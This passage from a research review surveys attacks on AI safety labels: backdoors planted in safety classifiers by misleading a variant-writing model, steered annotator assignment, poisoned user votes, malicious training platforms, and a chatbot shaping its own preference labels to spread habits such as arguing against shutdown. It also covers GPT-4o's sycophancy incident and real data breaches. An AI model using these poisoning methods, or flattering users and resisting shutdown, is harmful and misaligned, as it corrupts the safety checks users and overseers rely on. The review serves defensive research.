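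Some developers also deliberately accept many false positives, which could make a few extra ones harder to notice. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a "safety margin" that blocks some harmless requests out of caution. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that Anthropic expected many false positives for legitimate biology users, whose blocked requests went to a less capable model. Developers could easily mistake a sudden rise in refusals on one biological topic for the caution they intended.

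### Making a classifier pass harmful requests

Huang and colleagues also carried out the opposite attack, making the classifier miss up to 96% of 100 harmful queries when the trigger was present, again at a poisoning rate of 1%. They could not plant the backdoor by labelling harmful queries harmless, as Bowers and colleagues did, because this pipeline labels every variant "unsafe".

Their explanation is that a classifier can treat a feature that never appears in its unsafe examples as a sign of safety. Suppose a feature occurs in 8 of 3,000 safe examples and in none of 3,000 unsafe ones. A simple classifier that uses these counts, adding one to each to avoid zero probabilities, would treat the feature as nine-to-one evidence of safety. That could let a borderline request through by cutting its probability of being harmful from 88% to 45%. A blatantly harmful request would fall only from 99%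 to 92%, and the classifier would still block it.

Absence alone is therefore weak evidence, which fits the results for clean classifiers. With one of the triggers added, a clean classifier missed 6% of harmful queries, while the poisoned one missed 87%. The corrupted variants sharpened the contrast so much that the feature became one of the most reliable differences between safe and unsafe text. Clarke and colleagues' results with patched digits may involve a related effect.

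Huang and colleagues call this a hypothesis, but they have some evidence for it. In the later layers of Llama Guard 4, adding the trigger moved the activations for harmful queries towards those for harmless ones, while adding random text of the same length did not.

Even a feature that is rare in the safe examples can make the classifier miss harmful queries. One that appeared only eight times produced a 73% miss rate, and the trigger with the 87% rate belonged to a theme found in at most three training conversations. The classifier also responded to meaning, since a phrase that was related to one of the triggers but absent from the training data got 98% of harmful queries through.

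The highest miss rates overstate the practical danger, however, because they come from plainly worded harmful requests. A chatbot's own training would often lead it to refuse these even if the classifier let them pass, so an attacker would usually need a jailbreak that also gets past the classifier. For jailbreaks, the eight-occurrence feature gave miss rates from 0% to 67%, depending on the wording of the trigger and the type of jailbreak.

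When the researchers skipped the variant-writing step and put corrupted examples directly into the training set, the pattern reversed. The classifier missed 94% to 100% of jailbreaks with the trigger, but only 62% to 63% of plain harmful queries. Direct insertion also planted the backdoor in Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller Meta classifier with 86 million parameters. Securing the model that writes variants would therefore not stop an insider who can add examples to the training set.

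### Screening seeds and hardening the writer

The crucial step for an outsider is misleading the writing model. When Huang and colleagues tried the attack on product names with seeds that did not mislead the model, the false positive rate was only 6% to 9.5%. Both defences they tested target this step.

In the first, a language model screened each seed before the pipeline used it. The model missed 10.3% of corrupted seeds and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. In a set of 300 seeds with 18 corrupted, screening at those rates would remove about 16 corrupted seeds and 11 clean ones. Losing 11 real attacks does little harm, since the pipeline can write more variants of the rest. The two remaining corrupted seeds would supply about 7 examples, or 0.1% of the training set. That is well below the rate in the successful attacks, but the researchers did not train a classifier at that level.

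The screening model missed 24.1% of the corrupted seeds designed to make the classifier block programming tasks and 18.5% of those aimed at multiple-choice questions, both above its overall miss rate. At the overall rate, an attacker would need to submit about 175 corrupted seeds to get 18 through, compared with about 75 at 24.1%. A developer should notice either number coming from one account, but perhaps not if the seeds were spread across many accounts.

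Discarding a suspicious seed is safer than trying to repair it. When the screening system tried to remove the corrupted part, it deleted the entire text in 35% of the cases it had correctly detected and left fragments of the attack in 56%.

The second defence replaced the writing model with Meta SecAlign 70B, a version of Llama trained to resist instructions hidden in the text it processes. This model ignored the corrupted seeds in the attack on professional law, and the classifier's false positive rate on legal questions fell from 98% to 0%. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it covers only one subject and one type of attack.

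Huang and colleagues warn against relying on either defence. They wrote their seeds by hand and did not adapt them to the defences, so the results are a lower bound on what an attacker could do. They cite several studies in which adaptive attacks defeated SecAlign and detectors, and they expect automated methods to find seeds that mislead any writing model. Nobody has yet shown this in a full rapid response pipeline. An attacker could test seeds on a publicly available writing model as often as necessary. If the model were private, the attacker would get no direct feedback and would have to wait for the retrained classifier, then infer from its behaviour whether the seeds had worked.

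A more direct check would be to have a separate model judge each variant before it enters the training set, since both attacks rely on training examples that don't deserve the label "unsafe". Huang and colleagues mention filtering variants but did not test it. They worry that a strict filter would discard unusual attacks, reducing the variety that makes the variants useful. The existing classifier couldn't judge the variants, because it has just failed to recognise the seed. But Peng's method already assumes that some slower system can identify a successful jailbreak after the fact. That system could run the variants against a chatbot and keep those that elicit harmful answers.

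Testing the finished classifier can catch some failures. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers. Participants try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions, so they might happen to find an area where the classifier has been weakened, but they would have no reason to notice if it had started blocking questions about contract law.

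### Do speed, generalisation and robustness conflict?

Huang and colleagues argue from their results that a rapid response system cannot combine fast adaptation to new attacks, strong generalisation and robustness to manipulated training data. In their view, current designs sacrifice robustness to achieve the other two.

This is partly convincing, because a classifier that generalises from a few clean seed examples can also generalise from a few corrupted ones. The false alarms carried over to exam questions from a different source, and the backdoor to a phrase the classifier had never seen. A developer can't easily suppress this generalisation without weakening the defence against new versions of a jailbreak.

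The word "cannot" goes too far, though. Huang and colleagues neither prove a conflict nor report an experiment in which improving one property made another worse. In their test, the hardened writer removed the false positives while keeping retraining on variants, which is evidence against a conflict. They suggest that a model specialised for paraphrasing would probably write worse variants than a leading general-purpose one, but Peng's results suggest that this drop in quality would be tolerable. The strongest writing model reduced attack success by only about 40% compared with the weakest, and Peng's main results came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same size and family as SecAlign. The missing experiment is to retrain a classifier on SecAlign's variants and measure how well it stops new jailbreaks.

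The need for speed doesn't seem to rule out screening either. If building and evaluating a classifier takes under three hours and deployment can take days, a developer has time to screen a few hundred seeds and check a few thousand variants. In practice, other steps cause the delays. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that fixing privately discovered jailbreaks had taken longer than it had hoped.

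A developer can also rely less on seeds from outsiders. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties on three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. An attacker cannot directly corrupt the seeds such a system writes, but outsiders would still be the only source of any tricks the system misses.

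## Can the boundary be moved when every label is honest?

In experiments, researchers have moved a safety boundary without false labels. One method is to send each item to annotators who are likely to find it unsafe. The other doesn't need a dishonest organiser. If a chatbot's better answers share an unwanted habit, annotators who rightly prefer those answers also train the reward model to favour the habit. Checking for wrong labels won't uncover either problem, because every label is an honest opinion.

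### Choosing who judges what

People often disagree about whether an answer is safe, and a developer can rarely have every annotator judge every item. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies how the collector, the person who assigns items to annotators, could exploit this. The collector can't change the labels or the training procedure. The organisation fixes each annotator's workload, the number of people who judge each item and, where it sets quotas, the demographic mix of each panel. The collector knows how the annotators judged earlier items and can read the new ones, but has to assign the new items before anyone judges them.

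In the paper's simplest example, Alice and Bob each have time to judge one of two answers, one about health and one about politics. Alice is stricter about health, and Bob is stricter about politics. Suppose each says "unsafe" 70% of the time on the topic they are stricter about and 30% of the time on the other. If Alice judges politics and Bob judges health, the expected number of unsafe labels is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If they swap, it is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Either way, each person judges one answer and each answer gets one judgment, so the participation records look the same.

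In the general case, let ŷ_ip be the collector's forecast of person i's judgment of item p, from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe. Let m_ip be 1 if that person gets that item and 0 otherwise. A collector who wants a stricter classifier picks the permitted assignment that maximises

Σ m_ip ŷ_ip

Each forecast is the sum a_i + b_p + e_ip, where a_i is the person's general strictness, b_p is how unsafe the item looks to everyone, and e_ip is whatever is specific to that person judging that item. Because workloads and panel sizes are fixed, the a_i and b_p terms add up to the same total under every assignment. Knowing that Alice is strict in general therefore doesn't help the collector, who needs to know which topics she is strict about.

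The same freedom can overturn a majority on preference pairs. Liu and colleagues constructed a group of 27 people who rank three answers, with a 15 to 12 majority on each of the three pairs. If each person compares only one pair and nine people judge each pair, the collector can produce any combination of majorities, including a complete reversal, by choosing who judges which pair. This requires a close split, because no assignment can reverse a majority whose lead is at least as large as the number of people who weren't asked.

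### Effects on a safety classifier

Liu and colleagues simulated the attack with DICES, a dataset of people's judgments about the safety of chatbot conversations. In one release, 104 people had each judged all 350 conversations. The team used 100 conversations as the annotators' history, 104 for training and 146 for testing. The training set had 312 labels, three from each person and three for each conversation. They then fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter language model on the share of "unsafe" judgments for each conversation.

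They ran this design on two splits of the 350 conversations and also used a larger release with 144 people. The table compares the steered classifiers with the average of classifiers trained on six random assignments made under the same limits.

| Design | People | Training conversations | Judgments per person | Change in share flagged unsafe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | 104 | 104 | 3 | +63 points | 48 to 77 |
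| Split 2 | 104 | 104 | 3 | +5 points | 0.05 to 13 |
| Larger release, small set | 144 | 144 | 3 | +9 points | 5 to 13 |
| Larger release, large set | 144 | 432 | 9 | +6 points | −3 to 14 |

The gap between the first two results comes mostly from the classifier's threshold. Steering raised the average number of unsafe labels by similar amounts, from 108 to 137 in split 1 and from 98 to 120 in split 2. But the classifier flags a conversation only if its predicted probability of being unsafe is above 50%. In the original runs, classifiers trained on random assignments flagged 16% of test conversations in split 1 and none in split 2, so the predicted probabilities in split 2 probably had to rise further before any verdict changed.

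A later test supports this explanation. Steering up instead of down raised the average predicted probability by 0.24 to 0.28 in split 1 and by 0.25 to 0.31 in split 2. The share of flagged conversations rose by 49 to 63 percentage points in split 1 but by only 9 to 36 in split 2.

The results also depend on which random assignments serve as the comparison. In split 1, two random assignments produced classifiers that flagged 0% and 31% of the same conversations, so chance can have a large effect with 312 labels. In the set of 432 conversations, the steered classifier flagged 5.5 points fewer than the average for the first two random assignments, but 6.1 points more than the average for six others. Almost all of the difference between those two results came from the change of comparison, so this design shows no clear effect. The 5-point result is also uncertain, because a second way of calculating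 its interval gives a range that includes zero.

Two further splits of the same conversations also showed increases, of 50 and 37 points over their original random assignments, so the result on split 1 was not a fluke. With a different language model, Mistral 7B, the increase was 37 points on split 1 and 2 points on split 2. To match the steered labels in split 1 by flipping labels, an attacker would have had to reverse 94 or 95 of the 312 labels in a random assignment, or 30%.

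The classifiers were poor even without steering, so the 63-point figure is limited evidence about deployed systems. With random assignments, they missed 70% of the unsafe conversations in split 1 and all of them in split 2. The steered classifier in split 1 missed only 5%, but it wrongly flagged 66% of the safe conversations. A production classifier trained on tens of thousands of labels would probably have more stable scores.

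The collector also needs records that link past judgments to particular people. When Liu and colleagues linked 10 past judgments to each person instead of 100, while keeping all the anonymous data, the increase in split 1 fell from 57 points to 8. A developer could therefore weaken the attack by hiding named records from whoever assigns the work.

### Steering in both directions, and a partial remedy

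The classifiers in these tests flagged so few conversations that steering them towards "safe" could hardly change their verdicts. With a second dataset, verdicts could shift either towards or away from "safe". It contained hazard ratings of short road videos from 48 people, each of whom rated 18 of the 288 training videos. Three people rated each video.

With random assignments, the model rated 16% of test videos as highly hazardous. Steering the assignments upwards raised this share by 12.5 percentage points, and steering them downwards lowered it by 9.5. The average score moved by about 3.5 points in each direction on a 100-point scale. With downward steering, the model missed 86% of the videos that the full group considered highly hazardous, compared with 66% with random assignments. Larger panels, which can outvote a false label, helped little here. With six people per video, steering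 still raised the share of videos rated highly hazardous by 12 percentage points or lowered it by 9.

The remedy is to let the collector choose only some of the assignments. Liu and colleagues used a rule that ignores past judgments to fix half of the 864 assignments, and the collector chose the rest. The gap in average score between models steered up and models steered down fell from 7.0 points to 2.8, and from 9.0 to 3.5 with a different type of model. Every person still rated 18 videos, so the protection required no extra labels.

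The team trained models under this rule only for the videos. For the conversations, they calculated how much a hypothetical collector who knew every judgment in advance could vary the share of unsafe labels. In split 1, the range was almost 100 percentage points without the rule and 50 with it.

Two other remedies gave mixed results. The first fixed how many items of each kind a person judges. This narrowed the gap for videos, but in split 2 of the conversations the gap in flagged items was wider than with control groupings that ignored content. The second adjusted the video model's scores using 576 separate ratings. Shifting all the scores by a constant roughly halved the change in flagged videos, and both shifting and rescaling the scores left no clear change. This adjustment works only if the collector doesn't also control who supplies the separate ratings.

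### Malice, accident and disagreement

Liu's collector existed only in a simulation built from recorded judgments. The study can't show whether anyone does this in practice, or how well it would work where annotators follow detailed guidelines or machines supply most of the labels.

A developer can also skew a boundary without meaning to. For the safety dataset in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), six students labelled the prompts on which existing models were most uncertain. The developers divided the uncertain range into six bands and gave each student one band of about 320 prompts, without considering the students' past judgments. The students first labelled 30 shared prompts to align their standards. Even so, if one of them was unusually strict, the labels for a whole band near the boundary would be strict too, and no one could tell from the labels alone whether they reflected the student's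 standards or the difficulty of the band.

Quality control can have a similar effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators who judged more consistently also gave higher harm ratings. Drawing panels of five only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them from the less consistent half changed it on 11. A developer who keeps only consistent annotators to reduce noise can therefore also make the classifier stricter.

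Choosing which labelled pairs to keep can also change a model's behaviour. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selecting 25,000 of 740,000 existing preference pairs so that training on them made a chatbot more sycophantic.

It is often unclear what the unskewed boundary would be. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons annotators disagree: they may misunderstand the task, read a vague policy differently, or hold different values. Better training and checks can fix misunderstandings, and clearer wording can fix much of the vagueness. A difference in values is not an error, so the developer has to decide whose views should count. A majority vote hides that decision, and Liu's collector exploits it.

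Oesterling and colleagues built simple models that learn each annotator's rules from past labels. The models were more than 80% accurate when the annotators were language models. A developer can use such models to find out why annotators disagree, but a dishonest collector could presumably also use them to predict who will say "unsafe".

### When a chatbot shapes its own preference labels

Annotators often compare answers written by the chatbot that the developer is training, so the chatbot influences which answers they can choose between. Their labels record which answer is better but not why.

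Suppose a reward model adds *a* points to an answer's score if the answer is good and *b* points if it has some irrelevant habit. If all the good answers in the preference pairs have the habit and none of the bad ones do, the good answer always leads by *a* + *b*. The labels then fit *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 as well as they fit *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. The usual penalty on large weights favours the even split, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². The reward model therefore rewards the habit, although no annotator liked it.

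Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built such a chatbot in *Alignment Tampering*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained a certain common phrase, it gave either accurate, safe answers that kept mentioning AI or answers that told the user to do harmful things and didn't mention AI. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the chatbot's answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

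In the pairs GPT-4.1 labelled, only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of cases, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. Twenty human annotators produced a similar pattern, with 36% and 1.3%. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, since it chose the answer without it 79% of the time when two answers were otherwise similar. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels did favour the word, scoring the answer that mentioned AI higher in 77% of otherwise similar pairs.

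Further training with either PPO or DPO raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%. Only about a fifth of the prompts in this dataset contain the phrase, so the habit must have spread to prompts without it. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share from 20% to 60%. The answers also improved in quality, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought training was going well. The team repeated the best-of-N test with nine other habits, including promoting Tesla, claiming that one sex is superior and arguing against being switched off, and all nine became more common.

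Hahm and colleagues also mixed the skewed pairs into ordinary preference data. When 5% of the pairs were skewed, best-of-N selection amplified the habit about as much as it did with the original dataset.

But the skewed labels were only part of the cause. Four independent reward models preferred answers without the word, yet still made it more common under best-of-N because they correctly picked the better answers. When the team used the skewed labels to train two chatbots whose answers showed no link between quality and the habit, mentions of AI rose only from 10% to 21% and from 11% to 15%. Most of the danger therefore seems to come from that link in the chatbot's own answers. A clean reward model largely erased the harmful behaviour that Sanderson and colleagues had planted during fine-tuning, but it can't be expected to erase a habit that comes with better answers.

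The main experiment used an extreme contrast between good and bad answers. When the answers mentioning AI were only slightly better, best-of-16 selection still raised their share from 11% to 33%, but the share didn't rise when the two kinds were about equally good. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link arises naturally in standard training. Their experiments also don't show that a chatbot could learn to help with dangerous requests this way. Annotators would normally mark such answers down, and the method suits habits that they overlook or tolerate.

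Milder versions seem to occur by accident. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators tend to reward longer answers and answers that agree with the user, and that training can turn a slight preference for length into a much stronger one.

### Can training separate quality from the habit?

The methods that Hahm and colleagues tested either let the habit grow or lost much of the improvement in quality. The table shows how three reward models designed to resist misleading features performed with PPO. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained chatbot's answer to the original's, with a tie counting as half a win.

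| Reward model | Highest share of answers with the habit | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| WARM, which averages several reward models | 100% | above 90% |
| RRM, which adds artificial comparisons | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM, which discards information unrelated to the labels | 59% | 64% |

Collecting new labels from the improved chatbot and retraining the reward model didn't help until the fifth round. By then, both answers had the habit in 65% of the pairs, so those labels no longer favoured it. Quality also improved more slowly in that round.

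The team also tried to detect the problem by sampling 512 answers to each prompt and checking whether they formed two distinct groups with different rewards. The test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered chatbot and 2 for an ordinary one. But 56% of the flagged prompts didn't contain the phrase, so the test is better at raising suspicion about a chatbot than at finding what triggers the habit.

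A reward model could separate quality from the habit if it were trained on a pair of equally good answers, labelled as a tie, where only one had the habit. In the toy example, such a pair pushes b towards zero and leaves a unchanged. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes RRM as a method that trains on many tie-like comparisons, and proposes choosing ties by how much each one affects the reward model's reliance on the unwanted feature. But a developer must already suspect a particular habit to write a tie aimed at it. *Reward Bias Substitution* also warns that correcting one bias, such as a preference for length, can push training towards another, such as flattery.

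## Who could corrupt safety labels, and is there evidence that anyone has?

Annotators, labelling contractors, training platforms, ordinary users, AI annotators and company staff can all influence the labels that set a safety boundary. Experiments suggest most of them could do real damage. There is less evidence from actual incidents. Spammers have deliberately submitted false labels to Gmail's filter, and in 2026 criminals stole data from a company that supplies expert training data to leading AI laboratories. None of the incidents described below is a confirmed case of someone altering the safety labels behind a deployed chatbot.

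### Annotators and labelling contractors

An annotator can usually change only the labels they supply. Changing those labels is enough to move the boundary on one topic, but planting most backdoors would also require them to write some of the prompts, as the annotator does in Rando and Tramèr's scenario.

One person can control a large share of a small dataset. If the 12 annotators of Aegis2.0 had split the work evenly, each would have labelled about 2,400 samples, or 7% of the whole dataset. Bowers and colleagues needed 32 false labels to backdoor a classifier, so one annotator could supply them all.

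The experiments on preference labels don't show whether that person would be caught. They simulated dishonest annotators by editing existing datasets, so no supervisor had the chance to notice someone who kept preferring dangerous answers.

A labelling contractor has more power than any of its annotators because it recruits them, explains the task, decides who judges what and delivers the finished file. It could change labels after the annotators had finished, and their own work would still look normal. It could also shift the boundary without changing any labels, by choosing who judges which item, as in the simulations of steered assignment. Anyone who broke into the contractor's systems and gained permission to edit files would have much the same power.

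### Training platforms

Many developers train models with software that someone else wrote. TRL, an open-source library for training on preferences, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, published in March 2025, examines what could happen if an attacker built or altered such a tool.

The altered platform contains a small classifier that looks for the attacker's chosen topic in each customer's preference pairs. If it finds the topic, the platform reverses some or all of the labels on those pairs before training the reward model. Customers whose data doesn't include the topic get correct results, so the platform has a good reputation with most users. A targeted customer who rechecked the original file would find nothing wrong if the platform had changed only its own copy.

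The researchers tested this for the case of a customer who wants to reduce hate speech. They trained two small language models as reward models on 6,192 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. The platform's classifier flagged a quarter of these pairs as containing hate speech. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with the original annotators on HH-RLHF's test pairs.

| Hate-speech pairs reversed | Number of pairs | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
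|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | about 390 | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | about 770 | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | about 1,160 | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | about 1,550 | 59.1% | 63.4% |

The drops in accuracy look small because the test covers every topic. If a quarter of the test pairs also involved hate speech, and the attack completely reversed the model's preferences on only those pairs, DistilBERT's accuracy would fall to about 58%, close to the 59.1% in the table. GPT-2's accuracy fell less than half as far as that calculation predicts, so the attack probably only partly worked on it. A real customer would have no clean model for comparison and might mistake either result for the normal performance of a small reward model.

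The team then used the reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, with 117 million to 762 million parameters, for one pass of PPO. A clean reward model generally gave lower scores to answers from chatbots trained under the attack, and the drop was visible even when the platform had reversed only a quarter of the targeted labels. But the pattern differed between model sizes, and the scores don't measure how many more answers contained hate speech.

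This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it doesn't establish how strongly it would affect a current system. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The topic also made up an unusually large part of the dataset, so even the mildest attack corrupted 6% of all pairs, slightly more than Rando and Tramèr needed. A platform that targeted a rare topic would have far fewer labels to reverse, though there would also be fewer correct labels to counteract the reversed ones.

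### One user's prompts and votes

Chatbot companies also learn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of ordinary users. A user can choose the prompt and the vote but can't write the chatbot's answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this much control is enough to teach a model something false.

Their simulated user phrases a request so that the model gives a true answer on some attempts and a false one on others, then votes for the false answers and against the true ones. The uncertainty is important. Suppose the false answer appears with probability p. In a simple model of training, an upvote pushes the model towards that answer with strength 1 − p, because there is less left to gain as p gets close to 1. The user can cast that vote only a fraction p of the time, so the average push per attempt is

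p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when the false answer appears half the time and about 0.01 when it appears 1% of the time. Getting close to half was easy. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of attempts, Qwen2.5-7B in 47% and Zephyr-7B in 68%.

Hillel's team trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples of feedback, including 200 from the attacker. They mainly used KTO, a method that learns from single votes instead of pairs. They then asked the model ordinary questions, without the attacker's special phrasing.

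| What the attacker promoted | Chosen in two-option tests | Given in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of a made-up animal | 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| An insecure way of writing code | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of ability would not have revealed the attack. Adding more honest feedback did little to weaken it. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned financial news examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false story 73% of the time. They suggest that honest votes on unrelated questions don't counteract the false claim, which would also fit the results of Souly and colleagues.

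The open-ended results are much less alarming, except for code. In the other two areas, the model went back to its original answers even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it produced the false claim only 16% of the time. Inserting false answers directly was evidently far more effective than voting on answers. When the researchers inserted 200, as someone with access to the training data could, the model gave the false claim in 93% of open-ended answers.

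Insecure code was probably easier to induce because the model could already write it and only had to do so more often. Attacks on a chatbot's preference labels also worked best on behaviour the chatbot already showed.

The effect may also depend heavily on the training method. With DPO, the reported figure for the made-up animal was 5% in open-ended answers and 11% in two-option tests, far below the 65% reported with KTO. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call the DPO result comparable to the KTO result.

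The study shows that the attack could work on a deployed product, but under assumptions that favor the attacker. The votes were simulated, the models had 7 billion parameters, and all the feedback went into training unfiltered. A company might easily notice a hundred near-identical requests from one account. The attack also targeted facts and code rather than refusals. A user who wanted to weaken a chatbot's refusals would first have to get it to write a harmful answer to vote for.

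### What users already reward

Some users praise chatbots for harmful answers. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. The LMSYS conversations come from a website where visitors compare chatbots. The study looked for feedback in users' next messages, such as thanks or a complaint, rather than in votes.

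From each collection, the team took 1,000 requests that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 at random. An automatic scoring tool rated the requests that led to praise as slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers followed jailbreak attempts, and the users were encouraging the chatbot to go on.

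A developer who rewarded every answer that earned praise would therefore reward some successful jailbreaks, even if no user intended to poison the data. The number is unclear because the team gives no count of these cases. Praise of any kind was rare, and the language model that classified feedback as praise, complaint or neither was right only 55% of the time on fully annotated conversations. Refusals did not attract noticeably more complaints than other answers.

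The researchers trained two chatbots on the praise and complaints, with mixed results, but they measured general quality rather than safety. After training on feedback from LMSYS, one chatbot's score on a hard set of questions fell from 26.0 to 21.3, while the other's barely changed.

### AI annotators and staff

Language models now supply many safety labels, as in DT-Guard. An attacker could try to corrupt such a model through its training data, its instructions or the text it labels.

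The backdoored safety classifiers in Hughes and colleagues' ToxScreen collection are corrupted judges of this kind. A developer who labeled data with one of the worst affected classifiers would get false "safe" labels on nearly every harmful example that contained the trigger. A classifier trained on those labels could learn to make the same error. But the attacker would have to get the trigger into the text before it was labeled, and Hughes and colleagues' results don't show how much of the backdoor a second model would inherit.

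An attacker's text can also mislead an uncompromised model, as Huang and colleagues' corrupted seed examples did. A model that only chooses labels might be harder to mislead because its task is narrower. But a flaw in an AI annotator can affect far more labels than a dishonest person could, because the same model may judge hundreds of thousands of examples.

Staff with write access can change labels and examples directly, and perhaps also the test sets that would otherwise expose the change. For safety classifiers, this route has the best evidence, because the insider scenario of Bowers and colleagues included a test on data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers. But the researchers had permission, so the test didn't measure whether colleagues or access controls would have stopped a real insider.

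### False reports to Gmail

The clearest real case of malicious labelling comes from spam filtering. When a Gmail user marks a message as "not spam", that report can become a training label. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), written by the head of Google's anti-abuse research, describes advanced groups of spammers who regularly reported huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

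The four are confirmed attempts to move a deployed classifier's boundary with false labels, but Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them shifted the filter. The attackers had an obvious motive, because every message that got through could earn money. Submitting false labels was also easy, since anyone could open an account and report emails.

Other groups have instead used feedback to get systems to penalise legitimate material. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app. Bursztein also shows a black-market post about using Google's systems to remove a competitor. He concludes that designers should expect people to abuse any feedback mechanism, and advises them to limit how much of the training data a small group of users can supply, a limit that Hillel's simulated company did not have.

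### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

User feedback has also changed a deployed chatbot's behaviour without an attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

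The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that votes can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the votes may not have been the main cause. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

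Before release, the new version did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release it. Part of the problem was that the user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up votes, the same kind of signal that had helped to skew the model.

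OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The case confirms that ordinary users' votes can enter a major chatbot's training, which makes Hillel's scenario more believable. It provides little evidence of how far one person could push the model, because the bias was spread over many honest votes.

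### What the Mercor thieves took

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from the companies that installed it, including Mercor.

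According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the malicious versions of LiteLLM to 27 March. Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) reports that the library's developers froze new releases on 25 March, so the 27 March date is probably wrong.

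Lapsus$, an extortion gang, later claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Accounts of the breach often mix the gang's claims with what Mercor has confirmed.

| Information | What is known |
|---|---|
| Personal details of experts | Mercor confirmed that the intruder downloaded some |
| Customers' information | Mercor confirmed a "very limited" impact |
| 939 gigabytes of source code | Lapsus$ claimed to have it |
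| A 211-gigabyte database of users | Lapsus$ claimed to have it |
| About 3 terabytes of video interviews and identity documents | Lapsus$ claimed to have it |
| Customers' datasets and labelling instructions | Press reports said they might be exposed |
| Altered labels or training data | None of these accounts mentions any |

Lapsus$ published some samples. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, lists what appeared to be internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* relays a report that OpenAI, a Mercor customer, was investigating whether its training data had leaked.

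Mercor (2026) reported on 25 June that its investigation found the breach had affected sensitive information about only a small number of its nearly five million experts. It said the effect on customers was limited because many of them run the work on their own platforms. That would also have kept the intruder from accessing many labels.

Mercor, which has an interest in reassuring its customers, wrote that all the leading laboratories had increased their work with it in recent months. That is hard to reconcile with Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, which reports that Meta, which had paused its projects with Mercor in April, said it had ended them permanently.

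The breach therefore shows that access was exposed. Mercor's update doesn't address whether anyone changed training data, so it neither supports nor rules out tampering. The malicious code was designed to collect keys to cloud accounts and databases. Such keys sometimes let their holder edit files as well as read them, but the accounts of the breach don't specify what these keys allowed. The groups involved make their money from extortion, though, and had little to gain by altering a label.

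If the thieves did take labelling instructions or datasets, they or a buyer could use them later. Several of the most efficient attacks on preference labels require seeing the whole dataset, which a stolen copy would allow.

A second case from the same year came closer to tampering. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins at Fireworks, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 companies. In the second, the intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider, ran their own program there, and gained access to datasets and other AI-related data. Someone who can run programs on a machine may be able to change its files, but Fireworks described the harm as stolen data.

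### Why a successful attack could stay hidden

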